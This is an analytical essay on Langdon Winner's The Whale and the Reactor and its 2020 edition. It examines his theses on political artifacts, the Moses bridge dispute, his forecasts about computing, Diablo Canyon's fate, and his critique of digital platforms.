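# Langdon Winner on digital platforms in the 2020 edition of The Whale and the Reactor

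## The 1986 book and what the 2020 edition added

*The Whale and the Reactor* is a book of essays on technology and politics by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. The University of Chicago Press published it in 1986 and released a second edition in March 2020, for which Winner wrote a new preface, an afterword and a chapter on the internet as a public realm. The new chapter builds on the 1986 essays to discuss the age of digital platforms, online services such as Facebook, Google or Amazon that a company uses to host and control other people's communication or trade.

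Winner studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s under the democratic theorist Sheldon Wolin, who also advised him. He wrote rock criticism for *Rolling Stone* while writing his first book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977) (Bennett, 2021, *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*). By 2020 he held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. In August of that year, his peers in the field gave him the Bernal Prize, a career award, which Gallagher (2020) announced for the institute in *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*.

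The central claim of *The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986) is that a society choosing an energy system or a communications network also chooses a form of social and political life, and with it the kind of people its members will become. Winner wanted citizens to make that choice openly and to be ready to refuse some of what engineers can build, which is why he subtitled the book *A Search for Limits in an Age of High Technology*. He expected readers to call this "antitechnology" and thought the label lazy, since nobody accuses a literary critic of being against literature.

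### Technologies as forms of life

Winner complained that philosophers had written remarkably little about technology. He blamed the general faith in progress and the habit of sorting all dealings with technical things into making and use. On this view, making is the business of engineers, and use means occasionally picking up a tool, doing something with it and putting it down. Since a knife can slice a loaf or stab a passer-by, the knife itself seems morally neutral, and only the person holding it can be judged.

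This picture leaves out how technical things structure what people do. Winner's example is two neighbours going down the same street, one on foot and the other in a car. The walker can stop at a shop window or talk to a stranger, while the driver has to navigate obstacles. The driver slows down, sounds the horn and shouts an invitation to dinner. The walker is startled and cannot make out the words over the traffic, and then another car honks from behind and the driver has to move on. Nobody has misused a car, yet an ordinary act of friendliness has become difficult, and knowing about engines or traffic law would not explain why.

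Winner borrowed the phrase "forms of life" for such patterns from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used it to argue that speaking a language is part of an activity and not merely naming things. Telephones, cars, electric light and computers become forms of life, in Winner's sense, once people can hardly imagine living without them. His example was television. In surveys he cited, Americans watched about seven hours a day, and television had become what people talked about at work and at school, so nobody could turn it off in the larger sense, even though anyone could switch off a set. He took a related idea from Karl Marx, that people who change the shape of material things also change themselves.

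A writer for The New Atlantis doubted that Wittgenstein's ideas about language carry over well to technology. The objection has some merit, since Wittgenstein treated forms of life as given, to be accepted, whereas Winner wanted to judge them. Winner had noticed the difficulty himself. He wrote that applying Wittgenstein to technology leaves little more than "a passive traditionalism", and that Marx's followers were hardly better, because they trusted history to put the machines to good use in the end. Winner borrowed Wittgenstein's idea because it was suggestive, and the point about the two neighbours does not depend on it.

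Winner said he was not a technological determinist, someone who thinks that inventions drive social change and people can only adapt. He thought that real choices come up in the course of technical change, and he was puzzled by how seldom people made them. He called this technological somnambulism, meaning that people let technology remake daily life without noticing or deciding. They ask whether a new device meets a need, improves on its predecessor, makes a profit or saves trouble. They notice the larger changes only afterwards and call them "side effects". Winner had little patience with the experts who then study the "impacts" of a technology, and compared them to people who pick themselves up after a bulldozer has run over them and measure the treadmarks.

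The sleepwalking metaphor could seem to excuse people, because sleepwalkers are not usually to blame for where they wander. Loeb takes up this point in *Does Facebook Have Politics?*, a review of the second edition, and reads Winner as still placing responsibility on everyone who lives in the world that technology is remaking. That reading fits the end of Winner's first chapter, where he asks his readers to admit responsibility for what they are making.

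### Two kinds of political artifact

The second chapter, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", first appeared in the journal *Daedalus* in 1980 and is by far Winner's best-known piece of writing. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within them. A made thing is a political artifact if its design settles a dispute about power, or if it needs or favours a particular form of political order.

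Many social scientists would have answered that people, not things, have politics, and that what matters is the economic or social system around a machine. Winner accepted much of this and thought it a useful corrective for anyone who studies "the computer and its social impacts" without asking who built the computer and why. But taken literally, it implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that once a researcher has found the powerful people behind a machine, there is nothing more to learn from it.

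Winner's example of a design that settles a dispute comes from Chicago in the mid-1880s. Cyrus McCormick II, who manufactured grain reapers, was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, the union of his foundry's skilled men. He installed pneumatic moulding machines in the foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. They were new and largely untested, and unskilled labourers could run them. The castings were worse than before and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone.

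Winner took the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, and his argument relies heavily on Ozanne's evidence about motive. Bad castings alone would prove little, since new machinery often disappoints its buyers. But Winner attributes to McCormick the aim to "weed out the bad element among the men". Given that aim, the purchase makes sense as a move in a labour dispute, but hardly any sense as a way to save money. Winner's more famous example, the low bridges Robert Moses built over the parkways of Long Island, has the same form.

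In both stories someone meant to do harm, but Winner added that an artifact can be political without such intent. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this, but Winner compared it to a card game in which the deck is stacked beforehand, so that certain players are bound to get better hands.

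This makes the idea much more useful but rather looser. If nobody has to intend the result, then many expensive machines that suit large buyers will count as political, and the phrase "settles a dispute" no longer describes them very well. Winner would presumably reply that the size of the consequences matters, since he allowed that many innovations change little about how people live, but he offered no rule for where to draw the line.

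Nuclear weapons illustrate the other half of the definition, artifacts that require a particular political order. An atom bomb is so lethal that whoever owns it must keep it under a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to any influence that might make its workings unpredictable. Loeb sums up the requirement as control and secrecy. It applies to democracies as much as to dictatorships because it follows from what the bomb does. In Winner's words, the "internal social system of the bomb must be authoritarian". A democratic state that keeps such weapons must therefore also stop the habits of managing them from spreading into the rest of public life.

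Winner called the bomb a special case and knew that most arguments of this type are weaker. He separated the claim that a technology *requires* certain social conditions from the claim that it is merely *compatible* with them, and conditions inside the technical system from conditions in society at large. Friedrich Engels, writing against the anarchists in 1872, made a strong claim about conditions inside the system when he held that a cotton mill requires obedience from its workers whoever owns it. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s made a weaker claim about society at large when they said that their panels suited a democratic society.

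The big industrial systems lie between these. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that railways could not run safely or regularly without a hierarchy of professional managers. Winner accepted that large systems tend to go well with central control. But he thought evidence alone could not settle whether they require it, since people have to weigh what is practical against other claims, such as a worker's right to a say in running the factory. He observed that these other claims usually lose, and that the discussion ends when someone says "that's no way to run a railroad."

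Flexible and intractable technologies call for different remedies. When a technology is flexible, people can argue about its design and change it, so it is useful to ask who has the power to choose between designs. The important decision about an intractable technology is whether to adopt it at all, because later adjustments won't help much. Winner added that one system can be flexible in some respects and intractable in others, and gave communication systems as an example. Anyone who applies the scheme to a digital platform therefore has to start by working out which of its features are flexible and which are intractable.

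### The second constitution

In the third chapter Winner combined these ideas using two Greek words, *technē*, a practical art or craft, and *politeia*, the constitution of a city. Plato had compared making a constitution to shipbuilding. Winner reversed the comparison, arguing that the builders of large technical systems are writing a constitution of sorts, whether they know it or not. The framers of the American Constitution studied and debated each of its features. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller also shaped how later generations would live, but they were thinking about profit, control of their organisations and the pleasure of inventing.

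Winner listed the results. Control had moved to a few centres. Organisations had grown to a size that earlier generations would have called gigantic, and were run through a chain of command. Older ways of working, such as craftwork and small farming, had been displaced. The largest organisations had learned to manage the markets and public bodies that were supposed to restrain them.

Public debate could hardly address any of this, because critics were heard only when they argued about efficiency or physical danger. Winner told of colleagues who were studying electronic funds transfer, which was then new. They had concluded that it could shift power from small banks to large ones and that it threatened privacy. When they asked him how to get policy makers to care, he suggested they try to show that it causes cancer in laboratory animals.

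Winner proposed that citizens judge technologies as they would judge laws, by asking whether they are compatible with freedom and social justice. He argued that a society should keep out any inherently political technology that fails this test. The standard is demanding, and Winner writes less in the chapter about who would apply it than about why someone should.

### The second edition

The 2020 edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* keeps all ten original chapters in the same order and the same three parts. Winner (2020) retitled chapter 8, which was called "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby" in 1986. Loeb found the vast majority of the book unchanged.

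| Part | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Opening matter | Preface to the Second Edition | New in 2020 |
| | Preface; Acknowledgments | From 1986 |
| I. A Philosophy of Technology | 1. Technologies as Forms of Life | From 1986 |
| | 2. Do Artifacts Have Politics? | From 1986 |
| | 3. Technē and Politeia | From 1986 |
| II. Technology: Reform and Revolution | 4. Building the Better Mousetrap | From 1986 |
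| | 5. Decentralization Clarified | From 1986 |
| | 6. Mythinformation | From 1986 |
| III. Excess and Limit | 7. The State of Nature Revisited | From 1986 |
| | 8. Risk Assessment: A Hazardous Pursuit | From 1986, with a new title |
| | 9. Brandy, Cigars, and Human Values | From 1986 |
| | 10. The Whale and the Reactor | From 1986 |
| | 11. Beyond Techno-narcissism: Self and Other in the Digital Public Realm | New in 2020 |
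| Closing matter | Afterword | New in 2020 |

Part II is about people who placed their political hopes in a technology. It starts with the "appropriate technology" movement of the 1970s, which tried to reform society by changing its tools, then turns to advocates of decentralisation and finally to the computer enthusiasts whose faith Winner called "mythinformation". Part III examines three words, "nature", "risk" and "values", that he thought had narrowed the debate about technology. It used to end with the memoir that gives the book its name, in which Winner sees a whale surface near the Diablo Canyon nuclear reactor in California. Chapter 11 now follows the memoir.

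The Agenda Bookshop record dates the new edition to 11 March 2020. This edition has 240 pages, while the first had 214, according to Weinberg's review of it, *A Wake-Up Call for Technological Somnambulists*. The University of Chicago Press misdates the first edition to 1988 on its page for the second. The original's copyright page gives 1986, with a paperback in 1989, and Open Road Media, which sells the e-book, uses the same blurb with the year corrected.

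Some of the three additions are easier to consult than others. Readers without the book can read Chapter 11 only in quotation, chiefly in Loeb's review, which quotes phrases and sentences from pages 187 to 195 and gives their page numbers. These quotations establish some of Winner's conclusions and much of his vocabulary, but not his reasoning. Those readers have only a catalogue description of the afterword, which the German bookseller Hugendubel reproduces and which mentions the planned decommissioning of the Diablo Canyon reactor. A Portuguese-language philosophy site carries the text of the preface in English, as Winner (2020), in *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*. In it, Winner looks back at the question he had asked about artifacts forty years before.

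## What Winner said had held up

Winner opens the new preface with the question from his 1980 essay, whether artifacts have politics, and its poor reception. He recalls that many social scientists dismissed it as absurd, or even harmful when class struggle, elections and policy making seemed more pressing. By 2020 he found the question coming up wherever people argued about platform algorithms, robots and AI, the future of work, or misinformation's threat to democracy. At times, he writes, his "once bizarre heresy" seems to have become "a weary truism".

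This is the plainest claim to vindication in the preface, and it is modest. Winner does not say that he answered his question correctly just because people now ask it, and their asking it does not show that he did. He calls it "now fairly obvious" only that material things can sometimes reflect political ideas and relationships. A reader can accept that truism and still doubt either of the stronger claims he made in 1986, that some artifacts settle disputes about power and that others require a particular political order.

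Winner credits the question to a long line of utopians, socialists, anarchists and urban planners, among them Robert Owen, Lewis Mumford and Jane Jacobs. He then goes back to the fifth century BCE, when Sparta demanded that Athens remove the long stone walls it had built around the city and down to its port at Piraeus. Winner finds two grievances in the historian Thucydides' account. The walls threatened to tip the balance of power towards Athens in any war between the two cities. They were also a sign that Athens was preparing to manage alone, when the Greek cities relied on one another against foreign invaders.

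The example doesn't depend on a secret motive, since the Spartans were open about what they wanted. It is also a rather easy case. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges had remarked two decades earlier that students of technology hardly dispute the power of a wall to keep people out. A sceptic could add that Sparta's quarrel was with the Athenians, not their walls. But the Spartans asked for the walls to be demolished when they might have asked for a promise, and this part of the story does support Winner, because Athens could have broken a promise much faster than it could have rebuilt the walls.

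### The Moses bridges

Winner's next example is his most famous, but it has held up less well than the previous one. Robert Moses directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) described about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses were twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. One result was that they had less access to Jones Beach, Moses's much admired public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

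The bridge story comes from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Caro's evidence to two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses. Caro writes that Moses instructed Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who told Caro that he had noticed how low one bridge looked, bought a yardstick and measured the next one at eleven feet. Koppelman said he then knew what Moses had done. Of the two, only Shapiro was in a position to report an order, since Koppelman inferred Moses's intent from a measurement made almost half a century after Moses had started building.

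In the preface Winner relies on Koppelman alone. He describes Koppelman as Moses's associate and presents him as recalling what Moses intended, which makes an inference sound like testimony. Winner also misplaces the bridges, putting them over the "Long Island Expressway" rather than over the parkways, as he had in 1980 and 1986. The Expressway is a separate road, which Moses built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion. The error matters because the dispute about the bridges depends on what kind of road a parkway is.

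American parkways were closed to buses, lorries and other commercial traffic whatever the height of their bridges. A specialist in scenic roads told Joerges that the rule went back to the nineteenth century, when parkways were carriage drives through long strips of park. Joerges knew of one exception from the period, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus companies won access after a heated debate. So Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and he had little reason to pay for higher bridges. People without cars could also take the railway, which had served Long Island since 1877, or use the ordinary roads that ran beside and across the parkways.

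This is strong evidence against the effect Winner described, because a rule was already keeping buses off the parkways. It is weaker evidence about the motive, since someone who likes a ban may well build something to back it up, and a bridge is harder to remove than a regulation is to repeal. Joerges accepted that Moses vetoed the railway branch and disputed only that this proved him a racist. Joerges found no source older than Caro for the story of the order, but nothing he cites shows that Shapiro made it up.

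Joerges soon played down the factual dispute. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper had answered him by calling the story an urban legend that nobody could ever settle. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denied that he had tried to prove Winner wrong about the facts, and said that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument. He wanted teachers to handle such parables with care. He also doubted that Winner's thesis held for any technical artifact, because he thought that the power of a bridge or a building lies in the rules about who may use it and hardly ever in its shape. The bus ban fits this view very well. The tomato harvester from Winner's 1986 chapter fits it less well, because the machine's size and price, rather than any rule, stopped small growers from using it.

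Winner did not address these objections when he retold the story in 2020. He wrote that Moses's support for segregation was "today, of course" widely recognized, but he allowed for disagreement about the example, adding that "whatever one thinks of Robert Moses's bridges", they can inspire people to look for political artifacts elsewhere. He had similarly told Joerges in 1994 that his own point was "not explanatory" but about political choices. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh took nearly the same position in *The Public Thing*, accepting Joerges's correction but holding that the story still illustrates how artifacts can have political consequences, intended or not.

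This is a fair defence of the search, because a doubtful story can lead people to find sound ones, but it means giving up the bridges as evidence. The story may also send people looking for the wrong thing. Winner thinks the bridges fascinate readers because the constraint was covert, and he asks what other "underhanded schemes" the hardware and software around us contain. In 1986 he was more careful and warned that his examples of deliberate design seemed "almost conspiratorial". Someone who studies a platform's algorithm with the preface's question in mind may find no scheme and conclude too quickly that the algorithm has no politics.

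Joerges expected scholars to cite the story less over time, but they still cite it. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to the bridges and then discuss social media algorithms.

### Constitutions and oligarchy

Winner says in the preface that he wants readers to see artifacts as "constitutional phenomena", and that finding political artifacts was never his main purpose. In these phenomena, craft and constitution, the *technē* and *politeia* of his third chapter, are hard to separate. Such a constitution includes devices, technical systems, philosophical ideals, institutions and the habits of citizens, which together express the quality of life in a political society. On this account, the long walls belonged to the constitution of Athens much as its assembly did, because they helped determine how the city would live with its neighbours.

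The idea changes what a citizen should ask about a new machine. Someone who knows only the Moses story will ask who hid what in the design. Winner would rather have people ask "What in the world are we making here?", and whether the things they make express their best impulses or something entirely different. These questions make sense even when the designers meant no harm, so they do not depend on the example of the bridges.

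Winner then describes his "consistent, often frustrated" hope that some powerful and widely available technology would give people an occasion to remake society, with a more equal distribution of income, new ways for citizens to take part in government, stronger communities and an end to old injustices. Over two centuries, he writes, new technologies in transport, communication, industry and computing have more often been aimed at expanding the wealth and power of the few. People who proposed public institutions to counteract this were constantly refused. He concludes that innovation and political oligarchy have increasingly "emerged as fraternal twins".

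The metaphor of fraternal twins seems well chosen, since such twins arrive together without being identical, and Winner's hopes would make no sense if innovation always produced oligarchy. But he states his verdict without arguing for it. He does not consider that most industrial countries extended the vote to nearly all adults over the same two centuries. His claim that technologies "aimed" at enriching the few is also odd, because the growers' machine in his own book had done so without anyone intending it. The preface is therefore rather poor evidence that Winner was right, though it is good evidence of what he believed in 2020.

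### Mythinformation

The chapter "Mythinformation" in the 1986 book contains more specific forecasts about computers, which readers in 2020 could compare with what had happened. In an earlier version with slightly different wording, *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, Winner (1984) defined the word as the "almost religious conviction" that the spread of computers, communications systems and electronic information will automatically produce a better world.

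He reduced the enthusiasts' political case to a chain of four assumptions. People are short of information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and so wider access to information will strengthen democracy and make power more equal. Winner thought that every link was weak:

- **People are short of information.** What many people lack is the education to use it. The US Army was turning away recruits who could not read its manuals, and more information would not have helped them.
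- **Information is knowledge.** A new library does little for people who have never learned to use one. Winner noticed that computer enthusiasts seldom campaigned for libraries or schools.
- **Knowledge is power.** A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop. But knowledge may also leave people well informed and helpless.
- **Access to information makes a society democratic.** Democracy rests on the recognition that people are able to govern themselves and have a right to do so. If few citizens take part, Winner would give them more chances to hold office or better choices to vote on.

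He also doubted that cheap personal computers would let citizens stand up to large organisations. He argued that owning one makes a person no more a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. Revolutionaries had once placed the same hope in firearms, he pointed out, but the better-equipped side still crushed the Paris Commune in 1871.

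Much of this argument depends on the word "automatically". Winner granted that a computerised society could be democratic and equal if people worked to make it so, but complained that the enthusiasts hardly ever proposed such work. Some of them, however, were more cautious than he suggests. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, whom he quotes several times, wrote that computer networks *can be used* to make lives richer and freer. J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that the information revolution was bringing a key that *may* open the door to wider participation. Neither statement implies that democracy will arrive by itself.

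Winner's main forecast was that computers would strengthen groups that were already powerful. He expected large transnational corporations to gain most, along with public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces. He based this partly on empirical studies, such as those in *Computers and Politics* (1982) by James Danziger and colleagues, which usually found that powerful groups adapted computers to keep control. His best guess was that any computer revolution would be a conservative one.

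He also foresaw that banking, shopping and post would leave "digitized footprints" for others to collect and match. Even if nobody misused the data, people living among all-seeing data banks might decide that passivity was safest and give up activities that had once made up political liberty. Winner imagined them boasting that they did nothing a computer would find interesting.

Winner also worried that people would lose places to meet. Cash machines were replacing small bank branches, and work from home would remove the office, where employees might discover that they shared a grievance and act on it. He thought that without such contacts standing between individuals and organised power, employers, advertisers, news media and national politicians would influence people more directly. Companies would also no longer need to be good neighbours, since they could close an office in Sunnyvale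 and open one in Singapore.

In a sidebar to the 1984 article, Winner described a college tour his wife had led for seven teenage girls. The van was quiet because each girl was listening to her own Walkman. Winner saw in this a "self-centered consciousness" that would suit a world of people staring at screens. The title of the new chapter, which includes "techno-narcissism" and "self and other", suggests that he was still worried about this.

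In the 2020 preface, as the Portuguese site reproduces it, Winner mentions neither the chapter nor the forecasts. Loeb wrote that Winner's sense of what computers would do "was not wrong". One can infer from the line about fraternal twins that Winner agreed, at least about the concentration of power, since he lists computing among the technologies that served the few.

The record looks more mixed than Loeb allows. Power over communication and trade did become concentrated, and companies do collect the footprints. But Winner expected organisations that were already powerful to gain, and he was partly wrong about that, since Facebook, Google and Amazon did not exist when he wrote. The forecast of passivity is harder to judge. Winner complains in the new chapter of "wave after wave of toxic discourse" online, which does not suggest that people have been cowed into silence. But people who quarrel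 online may still hesitate to join a union or a protest. Testing the forecast would require evidence of what people refrain from doing, and neither Winner nor Loeb offers any.

### Diablo Canyon after the afterword

The afterword was out of date within three years. According to Hugendubel's catalogue text, it is about the closing of the Diablo Canyon reactor, which was still the plan in March 2020. World Nuclear News reports in *Diablo Canyon receives licence renewals* that the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had agreed with environmental and labour groups to close both units. State regulators approved the closure on 11 January 2018, with Unit 1 to retire in 2024 and Unit 2 in 2025.

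In September 2022 California reversed the decision by passing Senate Bill 846, which cancelled the regulators' approval, as Plural Policy's *SB 846* (2022) records. The law gave the plant up to five more years, ending no later than 2029 for Unit 1 and 2030 for Unit 2, and authorised a $1.4 billion loan to the company, according to the summary in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 846 (Dodd, Bill), Diablo Canyon Powerplant* (2022).

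Winner had observed in 1986 that practical necessity usually outweighs other reasons once a society depends on a large technical system, and the reversal fits that pattern. The law passed the same month a record heatwave pushed grid demand to an all-time high, and the plant supplied roughly a tenth of the state's electricity. But elected legislators made the choice in public and gave it an end date, which is closer to the open decisions Winner asked for than anything in his stories about McCormick or Moses.

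On 2 April 2026 the federal regulator, the NRC (2026), announced that it had renewed both operating licences for twenty years, Unit 1's to 2 November 2044 and Unit 2's to 26 August 2045. The state deadline still applies, so the plant may run only through 2030 unless the California Legislature acts, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) explained the same day in *Governor Newsom welcomes approval of Diablo Canyon license renewals*.

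Newsom said in August that he would not pursue a longer extension. *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations for California’s sole nuclear power* (Baustin, 2026) reported that this was the first time he had taken a position on the question. *Newsom won’t extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030* (Velie, 2026) reported that he left the decision to the next administration. In *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), the American Nuclear Society urged legislators to let the plant run until 2045, partly because of growing demand for electricity from AI and electric vehicles. It claimed the support of both the Democratic and the Republican candidates for governor, but two days earlier *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California* (Patteson, 2026) had reported that the Democrat, Xavier Becerra, was unwilling to commit himself. The society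 warned that fuel takes about two years to obtain, and that the question would pass to a new Legislature and a new governor in 2027 if legislators did not act before their session ended on 31 August.

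## Winner's case against the digital platforms

Winner gave a talk in New Delhi in 2018 called "Beyond Techno-narcissism: Self and Other in the Internet Public Realm". The book's new chapter has the same title, but with "Digital" in place of "Internet". A news agency story published by Business Standard that July, *Internet has democratised us but questions remain*, briefly summarises what Winner thought the internet had given citizens and what he thought had gone wrong. The reporter was a little careless and has Winner warning of "scrumptious troll farms", presumably a mishearing of "surreptitious".

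### What the internet gave citizens

Winner began with the internet's benefits. Quoting Yochai Benkler, a Harvard professor, he said that cheap computing, communication and storage had given a large part of the world's population the means to produce information. Citizens no longer had to watch the news passively or rely on the judgement of media managers. They could become "creators and primary subjects". According to the story, Winner said that in this sense the internet "has democratised".

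These words are Benkler's, although the headline presents them as Winner's own verdict. Chapter 7 of Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) ends with nearly the same sentences, including the line that everyone is now "free to observe, report, question, and debate". Winner was probably reading them aloud, and the reporter took the quotation for a concession. In a more limited remark in the story, which seems to be his own, Winner called it crucial that large numbers of people from different places and walks of life had seized the opportunities of cheap networks.

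*Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship* (Winner, 2005) gives a better idea of how much he would concede. Winner accepted that the internet gave growing numbers of people a lively and varied means of expression. He compared it to films, sport and shopping, which had arguably made culture more democratic because companies have to respond to popular taste. He doubted that this carried over to power and policy. He argued that online politics occupies the same political space as parties and governments, and is not the separate realm without hierarchies that enthusiasts described. He concluded that anyone announcing a democratic revolution should first show that more people now influence important decisions.

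This is a good test, because a citizen who starts a blog is no longer a spectator but may have no more say over a tax bill than before. Benkler's answer was that bloggers and their readers help to set the public agenda, which used to depend on managers selling audiences to advertisers. He also argued that a story could travel through the network by so many paths that nobody could suppress it or command attention at a single point, whether "by fiat or with the application of money". He was describing the internet of the mid-2000s, and this argument becomes much weaker if a few companies come to control most of the paths.

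### The maladies

In New Delhi, Winner then described a "new set of Internet maladies". Some people were using targeted messages, news feeds and computational propaganda (the use of automated accounts and algorithms to spread political messages) to subvert what others had celebrated as the sharing of information. Troll farms, whose staff post under false identities, let someone far away adjust political messages and sway an election. Winner blamed Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, which had "achieved unparalleled dominance within their spheres of enterprise" while governments made only infrequent and feeble attempts to regulate them.

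Business Standard does not explain how Winner connected his two complaints. One is about troll farms, which misuse a platform that someone else owns, and the other is about the owner's dominance. Splitting Facebook into five companies would not obviously stop the troll farms. One could argue that a company hosting most of a country's conversation has unusually good data for targeting messages, so a propagandist needs to use only that company. This would connect the two complaints, but it does not appear among the remarks attributed to Winner.

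Winner had been milder about the companies a year earlier, in his conference keynote "The Majesty of the Technosphere and the Twilight of Democracy". According to the Center for Law Science & Innovation's *S.NET 2017* (2017), he worried about people clustering with the like-minded, about trolls and harassers, and about the rapid spread of misinformation. He mentioned both government regulation and self-regulation by Google and Facebook as possible responses. He hoped that "face-to-face public gatherings will come back in style".

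### The pseudopublic realm

Winner's language in the book is harsher. Loeb describes chapter 11 as a commentary on the age of Facebook and the Trump presidency. On page 187 Winner writes that people "yield unthinkingly to various kinds of encoded manipulation", above all political manipulation, and to misinformation and "political malware". The word "unthinkingly" recalls the sleepwalkers Winner described in 1986, but here someone is directing them.

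Two pages later Winner warns that the internet "could become a seedbed for concentrated, ultimately authoritarian power". On page 192 he goes further and calls the internet a "pseudopublic realm", a space that resembles public life but lacks the conditions of democracy. He says the absence of those conditions "helps generate" toxic discourse, oligarchical rule, incipient authoritarianism and "governance by phonies and confidence men".

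The word "helps" rightly leaves room for other causes, since demagogues won elections long before online comments existed. But the causal claim is still a large one, and Loeb quotes the conclusion without any evidence for it. Bad government might also produce toxic discourse, or the inequality that Winner complains about elsewhere might cause both.

In the 2005 essay, Winner described what he saw as the conditions of democracy. People with different commitments come together, argue, and eventually decide on a course of action. When they meet face to face, they sometimes feel the need to compromise. Online, they can post a few insults and leave, whereas people in a town have to face their neighbours the next day.

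If Winner still meant this in 2020, he was objecting to more than bad manners. Even a perfectly polite online forum would be a pseudopublic realm if its members never had to decide anything together or live with the result, so better moderation would not be enough to meet his objection.

In the last quoted passage, on page 195, Winner complains that the response to "abuses of online power" still puts the most emphasis on "the concerns of consumerism and techno-narcissism". Loeb does not define "techno-narcissism". Judging by the chapter's title, it means a self-centred attitude to digital technology, as opposed to concern for other people and public life.

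It is less clear whose attitude this is. In Jung Page's undated interview *On Technologies as Forms of Life and Other Matters*, the interviewee, apparently Winner, says that the prophets of digital democracy "score high on narcissism, low on sympathy for the human condition". On that reading, the narcissists are the technology's promoters, whereas in Winner's 1984 story about seven girls listening to seven Walkmans, they were its users. The distinction matters because users might cure themselves by changing their habits, while self-absorption among promoters would be a reason to take decisions away from them.

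### What was new since 2005

Winner had already made much of this case in his 2005 essay, when Facebook was still a site for students. He traced American "techno-euphoria" back through radio, the telegraph, the railways and the canals, each of which was supposed to give ordinary people more power. He quoted Benjamin Ide Wheeler, an early twentieth-century president of the University of California, whose motto for the nation was "Boost, don't knock". Where that attitude prevails, anyone who asks for a debate about a new technology seems to be getting in the way.

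Winner then compared the promises with what had happened. Some 61 million registered voters did not vote in the 2004 presidential election, although it was hotly contested. The political scientist Robert Putnam had found that Americans' involvement in civic life had been declining since the Second World War. This is evidence against the idea that the internet had revived democracy, but it doesn't show that the internet had done any harm, since the decline began decades earlier and Putnam suspected television was the main cause.

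His example of redistricting is more telling. Party strategists were drawing congressional districts with computer models that could predict voting preferences down to particular street intersections. Winner wrote that decisions based on such data had cut the number of competitive House seats to fewer than 40 out of 435. He acknowledged that politicians had always drawn districts for partisan ends, but the software made them much better at it. Enthusiasts were admiring blogs and online fund-raising, and hardly anyone noticed this use of computers, which gave many voters good reason to stay at home. The people who already had power gained most from the machines, as Winner had forecast in 1986.

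He also described what others would later call filter bubbles. A newspaper editor had to please a broad range of readers, so someone who bought the paper for the sport would at least see the other headlines. On the web, the same reader could remove everything but the sport. Discussion groups also let people with similar views confirm one another's opinions and pass judgement on outsiders.

Winner also complained about monopoly, but in the older media. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the rules on who could own American communications companies. Its supporters included "cyber-libertarians" such as Esther Dyson and George Gilder, who expected cheap broadband and thought that the market should shape the internet without public planning. Winner blamed the law for rapidly concentrating ownership of newspapers, radio and television in a few giant companies, though he added that "many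 households now 'have broadband.'"

The essay names no platform company. In Winner's 2005 account, readers narrowed their own news by choosing what they liked, and power was concentrated in broadcasters, publishers and political parties. By 2018 he was describing outsiders who manipulated what people saw, and he blamed the companies that owned online services. He had first criticised the internet for failing to change who held political power, but now he thought it might be making the distribution of power worse.

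His view of American politics changed much less. In 2005 he was already writing of oligarchy, plutocracy and "incipient neo-fascism", which he attributed to the lack of citizen engagement. A sceptic could point out that he saw the same problems before the platforms arrived, which makes it harder to hold the platforms responsible for them. He can still say that the platforms made these problems worse, and "helps generate" means no more than that.

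### Monopoly and the cult of innovation

Winner discussed remedies most fully in the lecture he recorded in July 2020 for the Bernal Prize. He published the text with a postscript in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021). He described an America of extreme wealth for a few and stagnant wages for most, and found the same tendencies "glaringly evident" in the monopoly power of Google, Amazon and Facebook.

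He thought that an ideology he called "The Cult of Innovation" was protecting this power. His essay for a general audience, *The Cult of Innovation* (Resilience, 2017), begins with "god terms", words such as "Revolution" and "Progress" that could once sweep up whole periods of history. In the lecture he accused his own field of joining the cult. Universities had originally justified many STS programmes as a way to teach engineers professional ethics and public responsibility, but scholars now described innovations more often than they questioned the reasons for them. Winner recalled asking a class of mostly engineering students how they saw their education, and thinking he was in the wrong business when one answered, "I want to be the world's first trillionaire."

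Winner was almost as hard on critics of the platforms. Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism (2019) examines how companies profit from tracking what people do online. Winner called it excellent, but complained that Zuboff had studied the subject for well over a decade and warned the public only when it was too late to do much. He imagined Zuboff years earlier, driving a loudspeaker van around Boston and Cambridge and telling people that their digital networks were "stealing and marketing the most intimate details of your life".

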